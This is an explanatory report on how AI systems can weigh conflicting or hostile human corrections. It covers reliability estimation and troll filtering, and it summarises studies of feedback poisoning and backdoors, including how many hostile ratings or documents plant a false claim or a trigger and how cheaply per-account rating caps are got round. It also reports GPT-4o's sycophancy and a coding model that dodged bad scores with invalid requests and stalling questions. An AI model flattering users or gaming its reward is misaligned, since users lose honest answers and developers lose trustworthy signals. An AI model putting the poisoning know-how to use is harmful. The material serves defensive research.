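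Another weakness of accuracy-based weights is that they can only fall, so someone with a poor record could regain influence by registering again. With five labellers and a step size set for 100 rounds, someone who is always 60% sure, and right 60% of the time, can expect a final weight of about 0.05. A new account that started at 1 would have about 18 times as much influence. Hao and Duan's analysis of newcomers assumes that they start with less weight than existing labellers, so the developer has to enforce this.

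Requiring real work makes each account take more effort, but a person with several accounts can still choose honestly in all of them. Ben can write long newsletters under three names without pretending about what he likes, so he spends more time but does not have to accept a worse newsletter. If a script can produce the work, he does not spend the extra time either. Fickinger and colleagues list extreme numbers of inputs among the causes of Tay's failure, but their work focuses on exaggerated inputs.

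The office can prevent duplicates by linking each request to a staff member and counting only that person's latest one. A public service could ask for proof of identity, but this would also turn away honest users who want to stay anonymous.

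## Can a system tell a hostile corrector from one who simply disagrees?

Once the office assistant knows who made each request, it can also estimate how far to trust each person. Christiano's algorithm protects honest users without identifying the liars, but it cannot choose one report for a whole team. An alternative is to weight each person's input by reliability, which Legion based on agreement with the crowd. Statisticians have a more careful method that works even when nobody knows the right answers.

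### Guess, score, repeat

The method is called *expectation–maximisation*. Dawid and Skene applied it to observers' errors in 1979.

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each person by how often they gave the guessed answer.
3. Use the scores to calculate how probable each answer is.
4. Score everyone again, counting an answer with a probability of 40% as 0.4 of a correct answer. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

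Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge whether ten draft reports follow a client's template, which the assistant has never seen. All three agree on two drafts. Ben alone disagrees on six, Ana alone on one and Chloe alone on one. Ana and Chloe therefore each match the majority on nine drafts, and Ben matches it on four.

Step 3 turns these scores into odds. Someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and someone who is right 40% of the time has odds of 0.67. If people make mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely at the start, then

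odds that an answer is right = (product of the odds of everyone who gave it) ÷ (product of the odds of everyone who gave the other answer)

On the draft where only Chloe disagrees, her 9 cancels Ana's 9 and leaves Ben's 0.67, so the majority's answer has a probability of only 40%. The method now favours Chloe's answer, because Ben's support for the majority's answer counts against it.

| Estimated share of right answers | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
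|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| After one repeat | 89% | 89% | 28% |
| After two repeats | 89% | 89% | 25% |
| Final | 89% | 89% | 24% |

If these estimates are right, Ben's answers are still useful, since the assistant can reverse them and be right 76% of the time. A person's answers are uninformative only if they are right about 50% of the time.

But the opposite explanation, that Ben is right 76% of the time and Ana and Chloe only 11%, fits the ten drafts equally well. The method reached the first explanation because it started from the majority's answers. If Ben is the only one who has read the client's new template, the second explanation may be true, and further repeats won't reveal it.

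### Trainers who give bad advice

Researchers have tested such estimates in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) had eight simulated trainers comment on a program's moves in a small version of *Pac-Man*. The trainers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, and each commented on about a fifth of the moves.

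The program estimated all eight reliabilities correctly. It learned faster than a program without trainers and did better than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time. In tests with one trainer, someone who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as someone right 80% of the time, provided the program estimated their reliability. When it wrongly assumed 80%, it performed much worse.

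The program could recognise bad advice partly because it had the game's score, which did not depend on the trainers. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, studied the harder case in which the system has only the trainers' answers. It starts with a weighted vote and relies more on calculations like those in step 3 as it learns about the trainers. Each trainer's trust score is

trust = (times right + 1) ÷ (times right + times wrong + 2)

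A trainer counts as "right" when they agree with the group's answer, and confident group answers count for more. If the group's answer has a probability of 80% and the alternative 20%, the system adds the difference of 0.6 to each trainer's total. A new trainer starts at 50% and moves to 62% after agreeing or 38% after disagreeing.

In simulations, 50 trainers were given 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with about five trainers answering each. The combined method was more accurate than simple voting in almost every test, especially when the trainers differed widely in reliability. Simple voting did slightly better only when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time.

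A second experiment showed that asking again helps. The program had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, with advice from five trainers. The less confident it was about earlier advice, the more likely it was to ask about the same move again. Over most of the range, this worked better than asking after every move, which needed about ten times as many questions.

Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If most of them gave the same wrong answer, the group's answer would be wrong and the trainers who gave it would get higher trust scores. The simulated trainers in both studies made mistakes at a fixed rate, whereas a real saboteur can choose when to lie.

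### Trolls and helpers

Public chatbots attract people who deliberately teach them bad behaviour. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated this with a program that learned to recognise unsafe messages. Half of its users were "helpers", who labelled messages correctly, and the other half were "trolls". Each user supplied about ten labelled messages.

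The researchers compared several filters. One trained the program on part of the data, predicted the remaining labels and removed any message whose label did not match the prediction. Another first removed everything from users with too many mismatches, then removed suspicious messages from the remaining users. The table gives the program's error rates after training, including those with a perfect filter that already knew which data to remove.

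| Type of troll | Behaviour | No filter | Message filter | User and message filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Does the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Labels everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Labels everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
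| Gaslight | Sends only subtly unsafe messages and labels them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's whole record helps because someone who mislabels one message has often mislabelled others. But removing all of a user's messages without checking them individually gave an error rate of 23% for ordinary trolls, compared with 19% for the message filter. Trolls label some messages correctly, and removing everything they submit discards those too.

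The best filter also raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when all users were honest helpers. With ordinary trolls, it caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

No filter worked against gaslight trolls, and filtering often made matters worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of the trolls' subtle messages, so the program had nothing to compare the false labels with.

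The researchers also used conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public. Paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring it alone. This supports judging users over time, but recognising bad messages is easier than recognising a polite but false correction.

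### When trolls are useful

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, extended the idea of reversing bad answers. He simulated 50 users, had five of them label each message, and used expectation–maximisation to sort the messages into two groups. The method used only the pattern of labels, not the content of the messages.

When 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the right labels with high accuracy. It did badly when the same share of trolls labelled 95% of messages at random, and was sometimes worse than a majority vote. Trolls who reverse 95% of their labels are right only 5% of the time, so flipping their answers makes them 95% accurate. When trolls label 95% of messages at random, they are right 52.5% of the time, so their answers provide almost no information.

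The method still needed a way to tell which group of messages was safe. Ilagan assumed it was the larger one, since a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. He writes that "trust has to be put somewhere." The office assistant has no such assumption to rely on when choosing between Ben's view of the template and the one Ana and Chloe share.

Reversing someone's answers also works only while they keep lying. If Ben were hostile and noticed the reversal, he could start telling the truth, and the assistant would turn his correct answers into wrong ones.

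### Reliability in newer training methods

These experiments used small programs, but developers have since built the same idea into methods for training large language models. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each labeller is while it trains the model. On real judgements from many labellers, it rated most as highly reliable and gave a smaller group much less weight. It lowers a labeller's score when their choices keep conflicting with the preferences the model is learning, so it could also give less weight to people with unusual but consistent tastes.

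*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses expectation–maximisation with three possible judgements: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The method estimates how often each labeller gives each judgement when each of the three is true, so it can distinguish someone who avoids taking sides from someone who reverses the answer.

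The method then gives comparisons more weight when reliable labellers agree. An even split gets a weight of 0.5, and unanimous agreement can bring the weight close to 1, so a three-to-two vote counts less than a five-to-nothing vote. But the method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. The researchers describe this preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, yet they still measure each labeller's reliability against it.

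### Corrections the system cannot explain

A system can also check whether it understands a correction. The cup-carrying robot can learn only about the features on its list, such as height above the table. If the list leaves out the angle of the cup and someone pushes the cup upright, the robot may wrongly learn to carry it at a different height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the robot learn less from pushes like this. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence in its interpretation is inversely proportional to

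(strength of the push)² − (strength of the smallest sufficient push)²

Suppose someone pushes the robot with a strength of 10. If 9.5 would have been enough, the difference between the squares of the two strengths is 9.75. If 3 would have been enough, because most of the push went sideways, the difference is 91 and the robot's confidence is about a ninth as high as in the first case.

The robot has learned from recorded pushes which confidence levels usually indicate a known feature. In simplified form, it multiplies its usual update by the probability that the push concerned such a feature, so at a probability of 0.1 it learns a tenth as much as usual. The arm still yields to the push, so the person can fix the current movement without teaching the robot a false rule.

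Twelve people tested this by correcting the cup's height or angle. When the robot did not track the feature they were correcting, the new method led to significantly better paths than learning fully from every push. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot did track the feature, the two methods did about equally well.

The main weakness is that a known feature may change together with an unknown one. In another experiment, people showed the robot how to keep a cup away from their bodies, and some of their paths also avoided a laptop. The robot tracked its distance from the laptop but not from people, so it confidently learned to avoid the laptop. If the office assistant tracked only length and Ben added a missing table of figures, it could make the same mistake and learn that he likes longer reports.

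When a robot has low confidence in its explanation of a correction, it has reason to ask what the person meant, but no evidence that the person is hostile. A saboteur can give a correction that the robot explains perfectly, for example by pushing the cup straight down onto the table.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose Ben wants numbers in sentences because his screen reader, which reads text aloud, handles tables badly. Ana and Chloe prefer tables. If the assistant applies Ben's reliability of 24% to this question, his request for sentences roughly triples the assistant's odds that tables are "right", which is worse than ignoring him. A liar, an expert who knows something the others don't yet know, and a colleague with different needs can all produce the same record of disagreement.

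Removing inconsistent people can also change the result for everyone. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that many inconsistent answers do not express real preferences, and this is a good reason to examine them. But the inconsistency was not random, so filtering it out favours some judgements over others.

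Developers can select people by criteria other than agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers chose labellers in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned only a few whose work was very poor, and hoped that a larger, more varied group would make up for individual mistakes.

A system can learn even less from anonymous choices between two answers than from a record of disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such data show only which answer people favour overall and by how much. An even split can have very different causes, which the system can tell apart by asking the same people again and letting them say they have no preference.

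| Cause of an even split | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups have firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but they must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the model, lasting disagreement is measured from 0 to 1 and equals twice the amount by which the first percentage exceeds the second. For the two firm groups, the difference is 50 percentage points, so lasting disagreement is 1. In simulations with 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 of each additional kind, a program could reliably choose between averaging out noise, personalising and asking again only if it had both kinds. A public service could collect that many answers, but a team of three could not. The answers also would not expose a careful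 liar, who gives the same answer twice and so looks like someone with a firm view.

The problem remains even if the system is only trying to find groups of people, not to detect who is lying. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that having each person choose once between two answers is not enough to find the groups, however many people take part. Opposite tastes can cancel out and look like indifference, as they did when the aim was to protect the worst-off.

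Offering three reports can reveal whether people disagree about length or don't care about it. Suppose half prefer long reports and half prefer short ones. They choose between 200, 400 and 600 words, and each person's score changes by 3 points from one length to the next. Under the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula, about 48% choose the shortest, 5% the middle one and 48% the longest. If nobody cared about length, each report would be chosen a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices among three answers can identify the full range of preferences under certain conditions, including a weighted-sum score and enough variety in the answers.

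They also use expectation–maximisation, but to estimate which type each person belongs to instead of which answer is right. They then train a model for each type, so a minority can have its own model instead of a low weight. When everyone must share one model, their method protects whichever type would lose most. That could help a coordinated group of liars, who would look like a type with strong preferences and could pull the shared model towards them.

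Economists face a similar question when people's choices seem inconsistent. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, looks for an explanation that uses few preferences and leaves few choices unexplained. This can separate mistakes from differences in taste when the choices come from a small number of preferences, but it does not reveal anyone's motives.

### Evidence that can settle the question

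A test question with a known answer can be very informative. Suppose the client rules on one of the ten drafts, and Ben turns out to be right while Ana and Chloe are wrong. If the three judge independently, this multiplies the odds that Ben is usually right, relative to the other explanation, by almost 200. Ju and colleagues checked their paid reviewers in a similar way, mixing in a conversation whose correct label they knew and discarding all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

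Test questions must look like ordinary ones, or people will answer carefully only when they recognise a test. These questions do not help with matters of taste, and a hostile person can answer every one about templates correctly and still lie about something else.

Outcomes provide similar evidence without a special test, as the score did in *Pac-Man*. If the client returns a report because the risk table is missing, the assistant learns who was right about the template.

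A person's record can matter less when they give a reason for their correction. If Ben says the client's new template requires a risk table, the assistant can check the template, regardless of how often he has been right. If he says his screen reader handles tables badly, the assistant learns about a need it had not considered and can give him a different version. People can invent reasons, but a specific one gives the assistant something to check.

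The assistant can ask the same person twice or compare their corrections over time only if each person has a stable identity. It should keep separate records for different subjects, since Ben may know the template well but the sales figures poorly. Yamagata and colleagues suggest changing their method in a similar way to detect trainers who are unreliable only in certain situations. These records also affect privacy. Ilagan warns that people may object to strangers checking labels on messages from their own conversations.

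The assistant cannot predict a person's first lie from their record, even a long one. Under the trust formula from Guo and colleagues, someone who has been right 99 times, with full confidence each time, has a score of 99%. If that person then lies about something important and the group catches it, the score falls to 98%.

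## How much can a few users change a model that learns from everyone's feedback?

A public chatbot has too many users for its developer to check everyone's record, so many developers assume that thousands of honest ratings will outweigh a few hostile ones. *Feedback poisoning* means giving dishonest feedback so that a system trained on it learns something false or harmful. Researchers at MIT and IBM tested how many hostile ratings this takes.

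### Teaching a model about an invented animal

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who, like ordinary users, could write prompts and rate answers but could not write the answers. The attackers used prompts to which the model gave a false answer about as often as a true one, and rated the false answers up. Attackers can't reward a false answer that the model never gives, and training can do little to strengthen one that it always gives. After training, the model also favored the false answer when asked ordinary questions on the same topic.

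The main experiments used a model with about 7 billion parameters and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them hostile. The researchers asked the model to choose between a false description of an invented animal and a statement that no such animal exists. It chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how closely the attacker's prompts resembled the later question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the developer would not have noticed the problem from that test.

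A model guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so the 51% means the model had lost its preference for the truth. Only the 65% shows a preference for the falsehood.

In a separate test with fake financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time. The baseline was already 34% because small models answer such questions badly. With 200 hostile examples out of 2,000, the model chose the false story 81% of the time. The attack worked almost as well in the first case, although the hostile share was about ten times smaller.

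The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 2,000 examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test, false content appeared in 16% of answers, but only when half of the 10,000 examples were hostile. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions with just 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

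The attack on the invented animal was also weaker under *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The attack produced the false claim in 11% of forced choices and 5% of open answers. The researchers call these results comparable to their main ones, but the figures are far lower.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. After DPO training in which 10% of the pairs were hostile, two models favoured the attacker's answer in about 99% of those pairs, up from less than 7%. Yet the attack had only limited success in changing what they wrote. DPO makes one answer more likely relative to another, so a model can always favour one answer over the other and still rarely write either.

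Hillel and colleagues used openly available models. Commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test, so these results do not show how easily someone could change a leading chatbot.

### Why numbers can matter more than shares

The hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction on one topic, while most honest ratings concern other topics and so do little to cancel them.

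Suppose a false claim starts with a 5% chance of being chosen over the truth. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is 2.94 points below the true answer's. If each hostile rating raises its score by 0.03, 100 of them raise it by 3 points, which increases the claim's chance to 51%. Now add 10,000 honest ratings on other topics, each of which randomly moves the claim's score up or down by 0.001. These changes mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.1, so the claim's chance stays roughly between 49% and 54%. But 100 honest ratings against the claim itself, each as strong as a hostile one, would return it to 5%.

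In this example, the hostile ratings are 1% of all ratings but 100% of those about the claim. Answers about a well-known subject are harder to manipulate this way, because honest users are likely to rate them too.

The calculation assumes that the developer trains on every rating. If the developer drew 1,000 of the 10,100 ratings at random, only about ten would be hostile, and the claim's chance would rise to just under 7%. Sampling would discard nine in ten honest ratings, though, and an attacker could compensate by sending ten times as many hostile ratings.

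Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Adding 250 hostile documents to the training text made models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but adding 100 did not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

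The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Whether an attack succeeded depended mostly on the number of hostile examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These findings support the explanation, but a trigger phrase especially favours an attacker. Honest users never write it, so their examples cannot contradict what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues also studied documents and model answers, not ratings, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

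Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else. Their explanation is that the ordinary lists helped the model link the hidden behaviour to the name rather than to lists in general. Unrelated clean data, however, weakened the effect. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

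### Training methods that resist

The share of feedback an attacker controls still matters under some training methods. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied ordinary RLHF, which uses a separate reward model. Reversing 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when a trigger was present. But the attacker had to reverse about 5%, or some 2,100, for the backdoor to reach the finished chatbot. Fewer were enough when training lasted longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* also cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed data set may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF.

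Attacks that fail separately may succeed together. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with about 90 hostile examples in an early stage of training. Later training on clean comparisons almost removed it. Poisoning only the reward model's comparisons also failed, even at 5%. When the researchers combined the two attacks, the backdoor returned. Developers need to test the finished model, since each stage can look safe by itself.

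### Programmers' edits as feedback

Code assistants can learn from how programmers accept or edit their suggestions. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a local test system that retrained on such edits. Nine hostile samples out of 85,082 were enough to produce an unwanted suggestion in 21% to 69% of attempts, depending on whether the attacker wanted an advertisement, a fake software package or an outdated security setting. The model had only 350 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to today's assistants.

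The effect disappeared after two more rounds of training on honest feedback, but returned when the researchers repeated the attack. An attacker would therefore have to keep sending hostile edits, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

A second test system, similar to a team's shared memory, stored users' corrected code and showed it to the model when someone made a similar request. It accepted 88 of 94 hostile corrections. More than half of other people's requests then retrieved at least one of these corrections, but fewer than 9% produced the result the attacker wanted.

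### When honest ratings cause the problem

Ratings can also make a model worse when nobody intends harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

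OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. Together, the changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI believes the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

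Here, too, many ratings pushed the model in the same direction, but they came from honest people across the whole user base. Limiting each person's ratings would not have helped, because the problem did not depend on anyone rating too often. Filtering out trolls would not have helped either, because people can sincerely like a flattering answer that leaves them worse off.

A model can also learn to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor retrained its coding model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Later it began asking questions to put off risky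 edits. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

### What a cap of five ratings achieves

Attackers have tried for years to manipulate the feedback that services receive. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional example from the same user.

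Suppose a chatbot's developer counts at most five ratings per person. If an attacker submits 100 hostile ratings, only five count. In the earlier calculation, those five would raise the chance of the false claim from 5% to about 6%. To get all 100 counted, the attacker needs 20 accounts.

The cost of 20 accounts depends mainly on how the service checks new users. Many sites text them a code, and an underground market sells access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $0.26 per verification in the United States and $4.93 in Japan for the year to July 2025. The last column of the table is instead based on a $100 subscription for every account, the yearly price Sun and colleagues give for one code assistant.

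| Ratings counted per account | Accounts needed | US verification | Japanese verification | Paid subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 | $100 |
| 5 | 20 | $5.20 | $98.60 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 100 | $26 | $493 | $10,000 |

The cap therefore stops a casual troll, but a determined attacker could get around it on a free service in the United States for about $5. Some purchased verifications fail, and if only 21% worked, as in one of the Cambridge team's tests, the cost would rise to about $25. Subscriptions are a much greater obstacle, although Sun and colleagues point out that attackers could sell or share the accounts afterwards.

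A cap on each person's ratings should be a fixed number, not a share of the data. A 1% cap would let one person supply 100 of 10,000 ratings, roughly the number that worked in the fake news test. With a million ratings, it would allow 10,000.

The developer could also apply the cap to each topic separately. An attacker who needs 100 ratings on one claim would still need 20 accounts, while an honest user could rate answers on many topics. This works only if the software can detect when differently worded prompts concern the same claim.

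### Delays, tests and reviewers

A delay between collecting ratings and training on them gives the developer time to notice, for example, that 20 new accounts are all praising the same claim. The developer could also ignore ratings from accounts less than three months old, though attackers can prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones. Waiting also makes honest users' ratings less useful. Jackson and colleagues retrain quickly partly because reactions to the current model are easier to learn from than reactions to an outdated one.

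Before release, a developer can test the new model on questions kept out of training. Bursztein recommends keeping a curated set of cases that every new version must get right, and comparing the old and new versions on the same traffic. Such tests can miss problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

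If an unusual number of ratings concern one subject, such as a company or a line of code, the developer can ask the old and new models open questions about it and examine any change in their answers. This could expose a planted news story, but probably not a backdoor if the developer doesn't know its trigger.

Automatic filters are a poor substitute. Sun and colleagues tried three on hostile code samples. The filter that caught the most hostile content found no more than 55% of it, and only about one in a thousand of the items it flagged was hostile. It would also have discarded 46% of the samples if all the feedback had been honest.

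Human reviewers can judge whether a claim is false or a piece of code is unsafe, but they cannot read everything. If 100 of 10,100 ratings are hostile, a reviewer who reads 100 at random will find about one, which may look like an honest mistake. If nine of 85,082 samples are hostile, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Reviewers would do better to read ratings grouped by topic, where repeated praise for one odd claim is easier to spot.

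Reviewers also need the authority to stop a release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company released it because test users reacted positively. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

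## How can a learned correction be traced, limited and undone?

If a harmful change gets past the reviewers, the developer can still repair the system by finding the corrections that caused it and removing their effects. The difficulty depends mainly on where the system stored the corrections. A written memory entry can include its *provenance*, a record of who gave the correction, when, and in what role, and anyone with permission can delete the entry. Training on a correction, however, changes many weights that other people's corrections have also changed.

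### Taking one person's influence out of the weights

Undoing a correction can be difficult even when the office assistant stores only a single number for report length. Suppose reports are 400 words long, and each correction moves the length halfway to the request. Ana asks for 200 words, which gives 300. Ben asks for 600, which gives 450, and Ana asks for 200 again, which gives 325. Ben then takes back his correction. It added 150 words when he made it, but Ana's second correction halved that effect to 75, so removing it should give 250 words. Subtracting the full 150 would give 175, which is shorter than anyone asked for.

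If the assistant has kept a record of all the corrections, it can work this out by replaying them without Ben's. Even then, the answer is reliable only if Ana would have made her second correction anyway. She may have made it only because Ben had lengthened the reports.

*Retraining* applies the same idea to a neural network. A developer who saves the weights every night can restore the copy from before Ben's correction and repeat the later training without it. This is practical for a small set of add-on weights but very expensive for a large model. Traces of the correction can also remain, because the later training data may include reports that the assistant wrote under its influence.

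*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model once for each example, with that example left out, so practical methods approximate it. These methods can help identify suspicious corrections but don't remove them. They can also miss a correction that several people have made, because removing one person's copy may change little. If four colleagues all ask for longer reports, for example, the model may still write longer reports after any one request is removed, even though the four requests together determine the result.

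*Unlearning* adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because tests cover only some of the situations in which the old lesson could reappear. For example, Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor seemed almost gone until they combined two attacks.

Developers therefore have no reliable shortcut for removing one person's corrections from a large model. Even a successful edit to one fact can damage unrelated abilities, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*. The paper recommends trying out new lessons in an external memory and training the model only on those that have repeatedly proved right. Under that policy, the model would never be trained on a disputed correction.

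### Four entries in the office memory

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, recommends storing each memory with its source, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. The entry should also show whether the memory is something a person said, a fact extracted from a document, or the system's own inference. An entry for a correction also needs a scope and a status.

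| Correction | Author and date | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 200 words | Ana, team lead, 2 March | Client reports | In force |
| Write 600 words | Ben, team member, 9 March | Ben's own notes | In force |
| Write 600 words (Ben) or 300 (Chloe) | Ben and Chloe, 16 March | The project summary they share | On hold until they decide |
| Add a risk table | Ben, team member, 6 April | Reports for one client | Withdrawn on 1 June, when the client changed its template |

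When the assistant starts a client report, ordinary software can select the entries in force for that document. The model then receives Ana's 200-word length and doesn't have to weigh it against Ben's 600. If Ana said only "too long", the assistant should start with the narrowest plausible scope, that one report, and ask whether she meant the others too.

While the third entry is on hold, the assistant keeps the summary at its previous length and tells both people why. Only people with a say over a document should be able to put its rules on hold. Otherwise, Ben could suspend Ana's rule for client reports just by objecting to it.

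Ben's withdrawn entry no longer affects new reports, but the assistant keeps it so that the team can understand old ones. If the assistant also logs which entries it used for each report, the team can find every report that contains an outdated risk table. Deleting the entry would not have corrected those reports.

The log shows which entries the model saw, but not which of them affected the report. The assistant can test an entry by writing the report again without it and comparing the two versions, which takes far less work than retraining a model. The comparison should be repeated, because models vary from run to run. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated runs of an AI agent with identical settings, in which about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse.

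### Counting support and objections

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a *guardrail*, a model that allows or refuses another agent's actions. Users report the guardrail's mistakes, and at the end of each day a second model turns the reports into broad rules. The system counts how many reports support each rule and how many contradict it.

The guardrail uses a broad rule only if its confidence score is at least 0.55. The score is a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, chosen so that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being higher. For a rule with *s* supporting reports and no contradictions, it is

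confidence = 0.05^(1 ÷ (*s* + 1))

This gives 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so an uncontradicted rule needs five reports. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven supporting reports, and a rule with five contradictions needs about fifteen.

When similar cases have led to opposite reports, LiSA adds narrower rules. For example, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. The guardrail receives these narrow rules and their counts whatever their confidence score, because they are meant to show where a broad rule may fail. In the office, the same method could show that people want short status updates but long incident reports.

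Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. The guardrail received reports only on cases it had judged wrongly, and in some tests the researchers randomly reversed a share of those reports. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure accuracy and have a maximum of 1.

| Method | No reports reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
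| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When reports were accurate, the narrow rules contributed most to LiSA's score, and removing them lowered it to 0.931. The confidence threshold mattered when reports were unreliable. With 20% of reports reversed, removing the threshold lowered the score to 0.854, because a single mistaken report could become a general rule and affect many decisions.

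Deliberate errors are harder to withstand than random ones. LiSA counts reports, so one person could get a broad rule past the threshold by filing five false reports. Counting each person once would help, but not against duplicate accounts. Counting is also the wrong test when someone has authority over the subject. Ana's rule for client reports should apply after one correction, and five objections from Ben should not cancel it.

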